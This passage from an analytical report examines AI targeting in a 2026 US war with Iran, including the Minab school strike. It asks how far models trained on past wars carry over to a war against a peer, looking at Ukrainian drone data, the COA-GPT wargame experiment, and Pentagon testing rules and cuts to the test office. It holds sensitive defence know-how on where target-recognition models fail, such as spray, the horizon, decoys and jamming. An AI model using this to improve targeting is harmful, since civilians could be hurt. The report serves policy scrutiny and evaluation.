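The sources do not agree on what the planners thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post that the list identified it as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The Post's sources also could not say whether the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff was responsible for updating the record.

The legality of the strikes is also disputed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on the same day, one at Minab and the other on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The State Department said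 it did not consider the mission's report credible.

The military's handling of the investigation is also disputed. According to Cohen, the DIA almost always reviews all the images and intelligence in detail after a strike like this one, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told him that the independent investigation replaced it, and that the delay since April came from having to examine failures that went back years. President Trump, who initially suggested that Iran itself had hit the school, said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

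### What kind of test this was

The Pentagon regards the campaign as a success for the software. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, called it "revolutionary" that staff could identify a target and act on it in one system, instead of the eight or nine they once needed. Cooper said that AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, so US leaders could decide faster than Iran could react. The deputy defence secretary made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme on 9 March, nine days into the war, so that decision can hardly have been based on the war's results. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform in the 2027 budget.

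The critics object to different things. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. After nine months Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. This is a fair criticism of the strategy, but it would apply even if the targeting model were perfectly accurate. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries that approval will become "a mere formality" as people get used to trusting the machine. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, thinks Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight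 at machine speed and should redesign it by agreeing in advance which judgements to leave to people.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards. A follow-up review can show whether a site matched its record. Without such reviews, 13,000 strikes provide no error rate for judging whether the models work.

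The war therefore does not show whether models built on counterinsurgency data fail against a peer, as critics originally claimed. Maven's engineers had in any case retrained its image models since Afghanistan. The failure at Minab was different because the record that misled CENTCOM was about Iran, and footage from another war would not have corrected it. That failure resembles distribution shift in one respect, because the information had once been right and nobody checked it after conditions changed.

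The evidence on volume is better. A state has far more targets than an insurgency, and US forces kept up hundreds of strikes a day for more than five weeks. At its peak rate, Task Force 714 would have needed over three and a half years to carry out 13,000 raids. Minab also supports the view that checking becomes the bottleneck once choosing and ordering get faster. Both findings should apply to a war with Russia or China, which would probably also open with prepared target lists, longer than those for Iran. The records may be better, since the DIA gives China more attention than it gave Iran's navy.

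How well the system finds mobile forces is much less certain. US aircraft soon controlled much of the air over Iran, though Iran kept shooting down Reapers. Yet *Missing Intelligence*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites reported US assessments that Iran could still field up to 70 percent of its prewar mobile missile launchers. Some of these may have survived in tunnels, where no camera could have found them, so the figure does not measure Maven's performance. But in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. If launchers remained when the list ran out, US forces were probably better at striking targets they already knew about than at finding new ones. A peer's decoys and air defences would make new targets harder to find.

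Iran also could not disrupt Maven as China might. The platform combines 179 feeds and depends on satellites, radio links and data centres, all of which a peer could attack on the first day of a war. The Pentagon has published nothing to show how the software performs when a third of its feeds fail or start to carry false data. The war with Iran would have been a poor test of this, because US targeting began from lists prepared before the fighting started.

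The Pentagon is already replacing Claude, the language model in the system US forces used in this war, with models from other companies. It labelled Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. US forces will have to learn when to trust the new models' rankings, even if they learned this for Claude in Iran.

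## Where data about a peer war can come from

Developers can get data about a war between peers by photographing the expected enemy in peacetime, using footage from a war that others are fighting, or simulating battles on a computer, and the Pentagon and its allies do all three.

### Chinese ships photographed in peacetime

The Maven team began collecting images of Chinese ships in 2023, a year after its models had failed to recognise Russian tanks in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that the team eventually showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She had also learned that, despite an enormous amount of data, accuracy was still well short of what anyone wanted, though she gave no figure for it.

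Warships should be among the easier targets for a model to learn. A navy has only a few dozen classes of large ship, each class keeps roughly the same shape for decades, and satellites can photograph the ships in known ports. The labels should be reliable too, because analysts can check a ship in harbour against its hull number. But finding destroyers at sea is much harder than recognising one in a demonstration, which doesn't show how many ships the model misses or how often it mistakes a Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese destroyer for a Chinese one.

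Some of the trouble at sea comes from the cameras. The Pentagon runs these models on video from vessels that may have only one camera, and Manson said that a single drop of spray can interfere with tracking. Spray would interfere less on a drone boat with several lenses. If it independently covered each of three lenses a fifth of the time, it would cover all three less than 1 percent of the time. In practice, the figure would be higher, because a wave that wets one lens will often wet the others.

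A camera on a small boat also sees very little of a distant ship, because the curve of the earth hides the lower part:

distance to the horizon in kilometres ≈ 3.57 × √(camera height in metres)

hidden height in metres ≈ (distance beyond the horizon in kilometres ÷ 3.57)²

Thousands of satellite images may do little to help a model on a drone boat recognise ships, because a satellite photograph shows the layout of the deck, while the boat sees the ship from the side. At long range, the boat also sees only part of the ship. From 3 metres above the water, the horizon is about 6 kilometres away. A destroyer 20 kilometres away is 14 kilometres beyond it, so the lowest 15 metres of the ship are hidden and only the mast and the upper part of the superstructure are visible. The Air Force found in its 2021 target-recognition test that a change of sensor and viewpoint can ruin a model's accuracy even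 when the type of target stays the same.

Peacetime pictures also don't show battle damage. Nobody has photographed a modern Chinese destroyer on fire, listing, or with its radar masts shot away. A model trained on peacetime pictures could therefore have the same trouble judging damage to ships that Maven's models had with wrecked tanks in Ukraine. The US Navy sinks a few of its retired ships in exercises, which provides some pictures of damaged hulls, but not of Chinese ones.

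Collecting data before a war is still worth doing, as the shortage of labelled data on Russian tanks showed in 2022. But it works better for the shape of a ship's hull than for the ship's behaviour, because a fleet at war would sail different routes and switch off its position signals.

### Ukraine's drone video

Ukraine has the largest known collection of video from a war between big conventional armies. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, has gathered more than two million hours of it from over 15,000 drones since 2022 and adds about six terabytes a day, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. The article summarises a Reuters interview with OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. The US Air Force's 56 Reaper lines would take about four years to film two million hours.

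OCHI's developers built it to show commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. They realised only later that the recordings could train AI. Ukraine's archive is therefore a by-product of operations, as the American one was, and because it is so large, most of it is probably unlabelled.

The labelled material is much smaller. Avengers Labs, a platform run by Ukraine's defence ministry, holds about five million annotated frames, equal to 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that they came from tens of thousands of combat drone flights, so the average flight contributed at most a few hundred. The frames are therefore much more varied than 46 hours of continuous video of one road would be.

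Most of the frames come from DELTA, the digital system on which Ukrainian units share maps, positions and video. They show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, filmed by ordinary and infrared cameras. The ministry illustrated *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* with a picture of four wrecked vehicles in a snowy field, each with a green marker. In early 2022, Maven's models could not handle wrecks or snow.

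The software trained on this data runs inside DELTA's video module and searches footage from drones and fixed cameras. Ukrinform's *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week* gives an early count of its detections, but the 12,000 may include the same tank several times if several drones filmed it. More recently, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time.

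The 70 percent figure appears to be recall, but the ministry does not say who counted the targets. Suppose 100 vehicles appear in some video and human crews notice 80 of them. If the software finds 56 of those 80 and only two of the 20 that the crews missed, its recall is 70 percent against the crews' count but 58 percent against all the vehicles. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate. The 70 percent is not directly comparable with Maven's 60 percent for tanks in Ukraine, because the targets and cameras were different.

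Even an archive this large is likely to have only short recordings of the worst-jammed flights, or none at all. When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the picture on the crew's screen breaks up or disappears, and there may be nothing useful to save. Many Ukrainian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and their video stays clear in places where the crew of a radio-controlled drone would see almost nothing. A developer who trained only on the clear video would overestimate how well a model would work over a jammed radio link.

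### Who may train on it

Ukraine opened its data in stages during 2026. In January it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for Ukrainian companies that it set up with Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). More than 100 Ukrainian companies now use it, according to the defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Foreign partners are joining a separate platform, Avengers Labs.

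Under Resolution 310, which the Ukrainian government adopted on 12 March, companies may train, adjust and test models but may not extract or copy the underlying data, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters. The ministry has 30 days to review an application. Each agreement has to state where and for how long a company may use the software, and whether it has to pay. Ukrainian companies use it free of charge. Foreign defence authorities can join through a treaty or a separate agreement, and any export needs a permit.

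| 2026 | Partner | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | Germany | Data from DELTA and other military systems, to train and improve models |
| August and September | Britain | Up to a dozen companies; no downloads; data anonymised and released after a delay |
| November | Denmark | The Danish Defence AI Centre trains its own models on the platform, without direct access to the data |

The British government calls its deal the first of its kind, although Ukraine had announced the German one four months earlier, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign government use the platform itself. Denmark's agreement also allows for Danish companies and research institutes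 to take part later, according to the ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

Ukraine has good reasons to keep the data on its own servers. Video can reveal where its troops are and how they operate, and the archive is one of the few things it has that richer allies cannot buy elsewhere. But developers who can't look through the data will struggle to find its flaws. If most of the pictures of air-defence launchers came from one region in one summer, a model could learn to identify launchers by the colour of the fields. A developer might notice this by browsing the frames, but probably not from a finished model and a score alone. The delay also matters, because a model trained on older frames may not recognise new kinds of drones or new ways of camouflaging guns.

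The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* partly addresses this by providing for joint assurance. The two governments will check models together, but British engineers may still not see the frames.

Britain's plans for the data are still quite broad. A defence source told Janes in August that the government was considering it for decision support and target identification. In September the defence ministry asked companies for proposals, especially for technology that works with poor communications or without satellite navigation. The early pilot projects are further from the battlefield. One, described in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects bases from protesters and spies. Another explores low-power AI chips for drones.

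Private companies are also training models on Ukrainian footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that the firm Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of it to train targeting models for drone swarms.

### Whether Ukraine resembles a war over Taiwan

Ukraine's data closely matches the war that Britain, Denmark and Germany are preparing for. Their most likely opponent is Russia, and the footage shows Russian equipment in a northern European climate, under jamming and with real losses. The archive from Iraq and Afghanistan contained almost none of this.

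The match is weaker for the United States, whose planners worry most about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Such a war would begin with ships and aircraft crossing a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The ministry's list of target types in Avengers Labs does not mention ships, although Ukraine has sunk several Russian ones with drones and must have video of some of those attacks. UNITED24 Media describes clips of a soldier jumping, or a driver swerving, to avoid a drone, but a landing ship can't swerve like a car, and a drone approaching it has to distinguish it from waves, escorts and civilian traffic.

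The drones would also differ. Fibre-optic drones are not expected to work in an invasion of Taiwan, Manson told The Wire China. A cable is practical for hitting a trench a few kilometres away, but much less practical across open sea. She sees this as one reason the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons there. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, hopes large numbers of autonomous craft in the air, on the water and underwater could hold off an attack for a month. Most of the images those craft need would have to come from the Pacific.

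Some of the Ukrainian data would still be useful. The ministry describes a common method in which an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, so jamming near the target no longer matters. Keeping a lock on a moving object as it grows larger in the picture is much the same problem whether the object is a truck or a landing craft. China has also bought Russian air-defence systems. If its troops got ashore, they would bring tanks and artillery, and parts of the battle could then look fairly similar to the fighting in Ukraine, although in a much greener and more built-up place.

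Using Ukrainian data for a war over Taiwan would therefore partly repeat the original problem. A developer who trains a model on Ukrainian trenches because five million labelled frames already exist is doing much what Maven's founders did with video from Somalia and Afghanistan. The new archive does fill some of the old one's gaps, including air defences and an enemy that jams and hides on a large scale. But more footage of trenches will not help with a task that involves ships at sea if the archive contains few or no ships.

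Data from one war can also go out of date before the war ends. Footage from 2022 shows long columns of Russian vehicles, but both armies now scatter and hide their vehicles because drones are nearly always overhead. Avengers Labs continually adds new frames, and anyone who uses the archive to prepare for a future war has to decide how much weight to give the older ones.

### Battles in a game engine

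Military AI needs more than images. A system that proposes plans would ideally learn from records of many complete battles, each including the orders, the enemy's response and the outcome. No such records exist for a war between modern peers, so researchers simulate the battles.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at the US Army's research laboratory. "COA" stands for course of action, the military term for one possible plan. The system used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, and the battles took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game. The game's tanks stood in for American Abrams tanks and its fast buggies for mechanised infantry, with new values for speed, range, damage and health.

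In the test scenario, 16 American units had to cross a river from west to east, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective in the far corner. The system worked as follows:

1. Researchers gave the language model a standing set of instructions. These included short excerpts from Army doctrine on types of attack and defence, and the two commands it could use.
2. Staff entered the mission, the position of the four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and exact coordinates. One version also received a map as an image.
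3. The model wrote several plans within seconds. Each had a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit, either to move to a place and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
4. A person chose a plan and asked for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrote it.
5. Software turned the commands into moves in the game. Every unit then followed its one command until the battle ended.
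6. The game engine played the battle several times and calculated a score.

The score was

score = 10 × (units that cross a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units that retreat across a bridge − friendly units lost)

This rule already reflects judgments about war. It assigns an enemy infantry unit the same value as a friendly helicopter unit, and it gives no points for reaching the objective. A plan scores 210 if all 16 friendly units cross the river, destroy all 17 enemy units and lose 12 of their own. A plan also scores 210 if all 16 cross, destroy eight enemy units and lose three. The rule rates these plans equally, even though the first loses three-quarters of the friendly force and the second loses less than a fifth.

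Goecks and Waytowich compared the system with a human expert and with four versions of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by playing the scenario repeatedly. The strongest of these had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The text-only language model, which had trained on none, had a higher average score than all four. With a map image added, the model did only about as well as they did until a person gave it feedback. The system's best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

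The language model also lost more friendly units than any other method, while enemy losses were about the same as for the other software. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because the expert and the reinforcement-learning software could give new orders throughout the battle, whereas the language model gave each unit one order at the start. This seems likely, and it makes the language model's score more impressive. It also means the experiment tested a plan that nobody could change once the fighting began.

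The results are less certain than they look. Each version's average comes from 50 simulated battles, but these were five plans played ten times each. The game has little randomness, so the ten battles with one plan turned out much alike, and a gap of 3.4 percent could easily be chance. The researchers also gave the same two feedback comments every time, and the second told the model to send only the scout to one of the bridges and the rest of the ground force, in two groups, against the enemy artillery. The improvement after that comment therefore partly measures how good the researchers' own idea was.

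### The enemy in the simulation

The enemy in these battles made almost no decisions. StarCraft's built-in software moved its units to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they waited and opened fire when an American unit came within range. Its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The enemy could not pull back, bring up reserves, jam radios or fake its position. The planner knew exactly where everything was, unlike a real commander facing decoys and short of drones.

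This is the main objection to simulated data. A simulation shows what happens if the enemy behaves as its makers assumed, and running it more often doesn't make the assumption any better. The point is easier to see if we write down what a planner wants to know:

expected score of a plan = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Each s is the plan's score against one thing the enemy might do, and each p is the chance that the enemy does it. Suppose plan A scores 250 if the enemy stays put and 50 if it counter-attacks, while plan B scores 200 and 150 in the same two cases. A is better by 50 points if the enemy always stays put, but B is better if the chance of a counter-attack is more than one in three. A game engine can roughly estimate the scores, but not the chances, because those depend on what a foreign general staff will decide.

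The assumption of a static enemy affects the two kinds of software differently. Reinforcement learning software is trained on that assumption, so after fighting the same static enemy 112,000 times, it may perform poorly when that enemy moves. COA-GPT learned nothing from the game, which only scored its plans, and its designers could describe a different enemy to it in a few lines of text. They argue that it can adapt to new forces and terrain without retraining. That is plausible, but they tested it on one scenario and list a more realistic enemy as future work.

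Planning staffs without AI have the same problem. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by three South Korean researchers, describes how staff study the ground and the enemy's capabilities and then predict what the enemy is most likely to do. The rest of the plan depends heavily on that prediction, and if it is wrong, troops may manoeuvre against an attack that never comes. An AI planning aid could make this worse by producing detailed plans so quickly that nobody rechecks the prediction.

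Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School, write that wargames offer practice in making decisions but neither predict a war nor fully reproduce it. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would not occur to him. They think AI could help, because analysts now concentrate on friendly plans and give little thought to the enemy's reaction. Software that plays the enemy with goals of its own might try something that no officer had considered.

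Simulation is useful for finding enemy tactics that its makers did not foresee, but only tactics that its rules allow. A program playing the enemy could find that a feint at one bridge draws the defenders away from another. It will never find jamming if the makers left jamming out of the game.

China has the same shortage of data. Its armed forces have no recent combat experience and, according to Black and Darken, have turned to computer wargames to make up for it. One Chinese system, Mozi, imitates a commercial game that the United States and many NATO members use. If the two sides prepare with similar games, they may make some of the same mistakes about how missiles, sensors and ships would perform.

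Simulations are much more trustworthy about the physical side of a war than about how commanders behave. Engineers can measure a ship's fuel use, a radar's range and how light falls on a hull, and a simulation based on such measurements can produce useful training data without a real war. Nobody has comparable measurements of how a Chinese admiral would react to losing three ships in an hour.

Developers can vary their assumptions about the parts of a peer war that nobody can measure. Simpson and colleagues warn that software designed for speed can fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep recommending decisions just as fast. They propose deliberately exposing a command system to small shocks so that it learns from them. In a simulation, this could mean cutting a third of the sensor feeds, halving the range of a missile, or having the enemy act in ways that make little sense. A plan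 that does tolerably well in all these cases may be a better choice than the one that scores highest in the case the staff expect.

### General-purpose models

The most serious reply to the critics is that the newest models hardly depend on old combat records. Developers train them on vast numbers of pictures and texts about almost everything, so footage from Afghanistan could only be a tiny part of their training data. If that is right, the conditions of the old wars should matter much less.

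One common kind of image model learns from pictures with captions. It turns a picture into a long list of numbers, u, turns a phrase such as "a destroyer at sea" into another list, v, and measures how closely the two match:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows. The model labels the picture with the phrase that has the highest similarity, so nobody has to label any drone video first. But the model can only make distinctions that occurred in its training pictures and captions. Many photographs online show Chinese destroyers from the side on a clear day, but few show them through a wet lens at water level.

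Ships are a fair test of the reply because they are common in ordinary photographs. Manson reported in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still poor, although general-purpose image models had been available for years. But she doesn't say which kind of model the Pentagon used, and no model can identify ships through a lens covered in spray.

The interest in Avengers Labs also suggests that battlefield images have kept their value. Britain and Denmark agreed in the second half of 2026 to train on data that they are not allowed to look at, and they would have had little reason to do so if general-purpose models already recognised everything on a battlefield. This evidence is indirect, because governments can be wrong about what they need. General-purpose models can still be useful as a starting point. Developers can fine-tune one by continuing its training on a smaller set of specialised images,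 which Avengers Labs supports. If Pierson is right about such models, this should take fewer labelled examples than training one from scratch.

The reply is stronger for language models. COA-GPT's model had no earlier battles in the scenario to learn from, yet it beat software that had played through more than 100,000 of them. It worked from a few pages of doctrine and a list of units. This result is good evidence that a planning aid can produce a workable plan without an archive of past operations. The model dates from November 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so they would probably write better plans.

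*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes more recent experiments in which language models played the leaders of opposing states in a military crisis, responded to each other and weighed the risk of escalation. In others, Claude, GPT and Gemini worked through attacks and responses based on the conflict between Iran and Israel. The paper concludes that current models can reason about strategy in such settings. A model that can play a national leader convincingly is useful for practice, but these exercises do not show whether a real leader would act the same way. The paper also notes that public evaluations of complete planning systems are scarce because of secrecy.

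A language model's broad training doesn't remove the assumptions of the people who wrote its sources either. Its training data includes accounts of Midway, the Falklands and much of the fighting in Ukraine. Its material on a war between the United States and China consists of wargame reports, official doctrine, journalism and novels, because that war has not happened. If most of those writers expect the war to begin with missile strikes on American bases in Japan, the model will probably predict that too. The model draws on many more authors than a game designer does, which may add useful disagreement but not observations of the war.

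Staff can make use of that disagreement. They could ask the model for ten different enemy plans instead of the most likely one, including some that they think foolish, and run their own plan against each in a simulation. Drafting ten plans would have taken a planning team weeks, and a language model can now do it in minutes. The staff would still have to decide how likely each plan is, and they can't find the answer in any archive from Iraq, Ukraine or a game engine.

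## Testing a model from one kind of war before using it in another

Wherever a model's data came from, someone has to decide whether the model is ready for a war its data doesn't cover. In the United States, two Pentagon documents set most of the rules for testing this. The rules include much of what critics of the old data want, but they exclude some systems, and the office that oversees the testing lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

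### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that choose their own targets and weapons whose software helps an operator choose them. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that such a weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive counts a loss of function as a failure even when enemy jamming or decoys cause it.

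Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that an earlier version said "ensure" where the new one says "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since no test can ensure a weapon's performance against an enemy who keeps adapting.

Several of the directive's rules deal with changed conditions:

- The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.
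- Testers must confirm that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive does not say how rapidly.
- A modified autonomous weapon needs new approval from three senior officials if its environment, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before.
- Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval. This may cover a weapon that moves to another war without any modification.

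In an urgent case the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approval, but that waiver does not extend to the testing.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) goes into more detail about data. It distinguishes four sets:

1. Developers train the model on a training set.
2. They adjust its settings with a validation set from the same population.
3. They share a test set with the testers, and this may also come from the same population.
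4. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves.

The independent test set matters most when a model trained on one kind of war will be used in another. Under the manual, testers must base the set on existing scenarios, such as those in defence plans, and include examples unlike the training data. Some of the set may be synthetic. Test plans must also describe where the data came from and how well it covers the expected conditions. A team that follows the manual therefore can't rely only on footage from the old war that was held back from training.

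Neither document sets a minimum score. The manual leaves that to each programme's requirements, which is reasonable for rules that cover so many kinds of system, but it means a model may only have to pass a very easy test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* also acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

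### Whether decision-support systems fall outside

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, but it covers weapon systems whose software points out possible targets or ranks them for an operator. It could therefore apply to a detector in a missile system but not to the same detector on an unarmed surveillance drone.

The Maven Smart System is hard to classify because it passes on orders to fire but runs on headquarters computers. If the Pentagon treats it as separate from the weapons it directs, the directive does not apply to it.

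The manual's definition of an AI-enabled system is broader and includes any software tool that uses AI, so it covers most decision-support systems. However, the manual exempts generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that picks and attacks its own targets | Yes, usually with senior approval | Yes |
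| Missile system that marks targets for an operator | Yes, without senior approval | Yes |
| Image recognition at a headquarters | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | Yes |
| Language model that suggests targets or plans | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | No |
| Casualty forecast | No | Yes |

Coverage is weakest for language models, which US forces were already using for targeting in the war with Iran. Exempting them made some sense in 2024, when few people knew how to test such models for military work. But as a result, the manual would apply to the image models in a targeting platform and not to the language model that summarises their results.

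### The test office since 2025

Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Operational testing means trying a system in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The office reports to the defence secretary and Congress, which makes it independent of the services that buy the weapons.

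In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's test office, which he expected to save $300 million a year. He considered much of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* agreed that the cuts might speed up delivery but weaken independent oversight.

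Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The table of posts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds up to only 89 before the order. It shows 45 by January 2026, so the Pentagon has restored some of the posts it cut. Over the same period, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had ended or merged. On these figures, each post covered two or three programmes before the cuts, almost six just after them, and just under four in early 2026.

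Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. One of the gaps in their expertise was electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and a tester who doesn't understand jamming is unlikely to notice that a test plan has too little of it. But GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

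Many newer programmes are outside the test office's oversight. A letter from two Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites GAO's finding that in February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. The directive's testing rules still apply to any weapons among the rest, but the service that wants the weapon runs the test without an outside office approving the plan.

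Outsiders can also see less of the results. The office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

A Pentagon AI strategy issued in January 2026 put more weight on speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and calls for suppliers to make new AI models available to the military within 30 days of public release. It also lets a board that meets monthly waive requirements that are not in statute. The directive and the manual are Pentagon policies, so the board could presumably waive large parts of both.

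Congress has moved the other way. A law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job, though the next request cut the office's budget by two-thirds. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write testing criteria and the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a register of AI failures and near misses. By 18 September the House had passed its own defence bill, and POGO, a Washington watchdog group, wrote that day that the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text.

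### How a 68 percent score can hide the problem

Suppose a model succeeds 70 percent of the time in the conditions of an old war and 30 percent of the time in those of a new one. The test set has 950 images from the old conditions and 50 from the new.

test score = 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68 percent

If 90 percent of the cases in the next war are new, the result there is

score in the war = 0.10 × 70 + 0.90 × 30 = 34 percent

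The test score is only two points below the model's score in the old conditions, but this test could hardly have revealed even a complete failure on the new images. The model would have scored 66.5 percent if it had got all 50 of them wrong, and 70 percent if it had done as well on them as on the old ones. Chance alone can move the score on a 1,000-image test by about three points either way, so an evaluator who saw only the total could not tell these cases apart. Adding a few unfamiliar images, as the manual requires, achieves little if their results are only averaged with the rest.

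Splitting the same results by condition is more useful. In this invented example, the model is looking for missile launchers:

| Condition | Test images | Correct | Share of the planned war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear picture | 950 | 665 (70%) | 10% |
| Forest, clear picture | 40 | 14 (35%) | 40% |
| Forest, picture damaged by jamming | 10 | 1 (10%) | 30% |
| Decoys beside real launchers | 0 | Unknown | 20% |

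The total is still 680 out of 1,000. When weighted by the last column, the first three rows contribute 24 percentage points. The decoys could add 0 to 20 more, so the forecast for the war is between 24 and 44 percent.

Even that range is too narrow, because the samples are small. One success in ten images is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45 percent. To measure a rate of 30 percent to within five points, an evaluator needs about 320 images, which should come from many different flights.

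### Checks an evaluator can make

Nobody has test data from a war that has not happened, so evaluators can only use substitutes, such as a planning scenario, footage of another campaign, or their own idea of what the enemy's jamming will do. They can still learn a good deal from these.

#### Listing and comparing the data

The first step is to list the campaigns behind the training and test data, with the dates, sensors and number of images for each. The manual helps by requiring that testers get access to the training data. With the list, testers can quickly find out if the test images came from the same flights as the training images. The list is less useful for general-purpose models, because their developers may not know which of their many images show which war. Testers also can't tell from the list whether a gap in the data will matter.

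The evaluator then compares the list with the planned scenario, condition by condition. The conditions might be ground, weather, sensor, camera angle, type of target, damage, camouflage and jamming. With only three possibilities for each of these eight, there are

3⁸ = 6,561 combinations

No team will collect images of every combination of conditions. One method the manual mentions is combinatorial testing, in which testers systematically choose cases to cover the possible interactions. Fewer than 20 well-chosen cases can include every pair of possibilities at least once, although each case needs many images. This could expose a model that copes with snow and with satellite photographs but not with satellite photographs of snow. Testing pairs could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, and it will miss any condition the planners never thought of.

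#### Holding out a whole campaign

Testing on an entire campaign that the model has never seen is the closest substitute for a new war. It works like this:

1. The evaluator sets aside every image from one campaign.
2. Developers train the model on the others.
3. The evaluator tests it on the missing campaign and compares the score with its score on held-back images from the campaigns it did see.
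4. They repeat this with each campaign in turn.
5. Developers train the final model on everything.

The gap in step 3 estimates how much worse the model performs in an unfamiliar war. US forces in effect ran this test in the field when they took Maven's models from Afghanistan to the Philippines. The largest gap is usually more informative than the average, since an average can hide one campaign where the model performed disastrously, just as it can hide one bad condition.

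For a model intended for a war between peers, the war in Ukraine is the obvious campaign to hold out for testing. Ukraine bans copying of its battlefield data, which suits a test set that developers are not supposed to see. But developers also want that footage for training. A possible compromise is to hold out only one front or one year, although that would be an easier test for the model to pass. General-purpose models may already have been trained on videos of the war, which are all over the internet.

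Iraq, Afghanistan, Somalia and the Philippines all had mostly uncontested airspace, so good scores on all four would show that a model works in new landscapes but would leave its performance under jamming untested. There are also very few campaigns to test on. If the next war were of the same kind as five earlier ones, there would be a one in six chance that the model would do worse in it than in any of the five. A war between peers differs from those wars in ways that should make the chance higher.

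#### Timing the retraining

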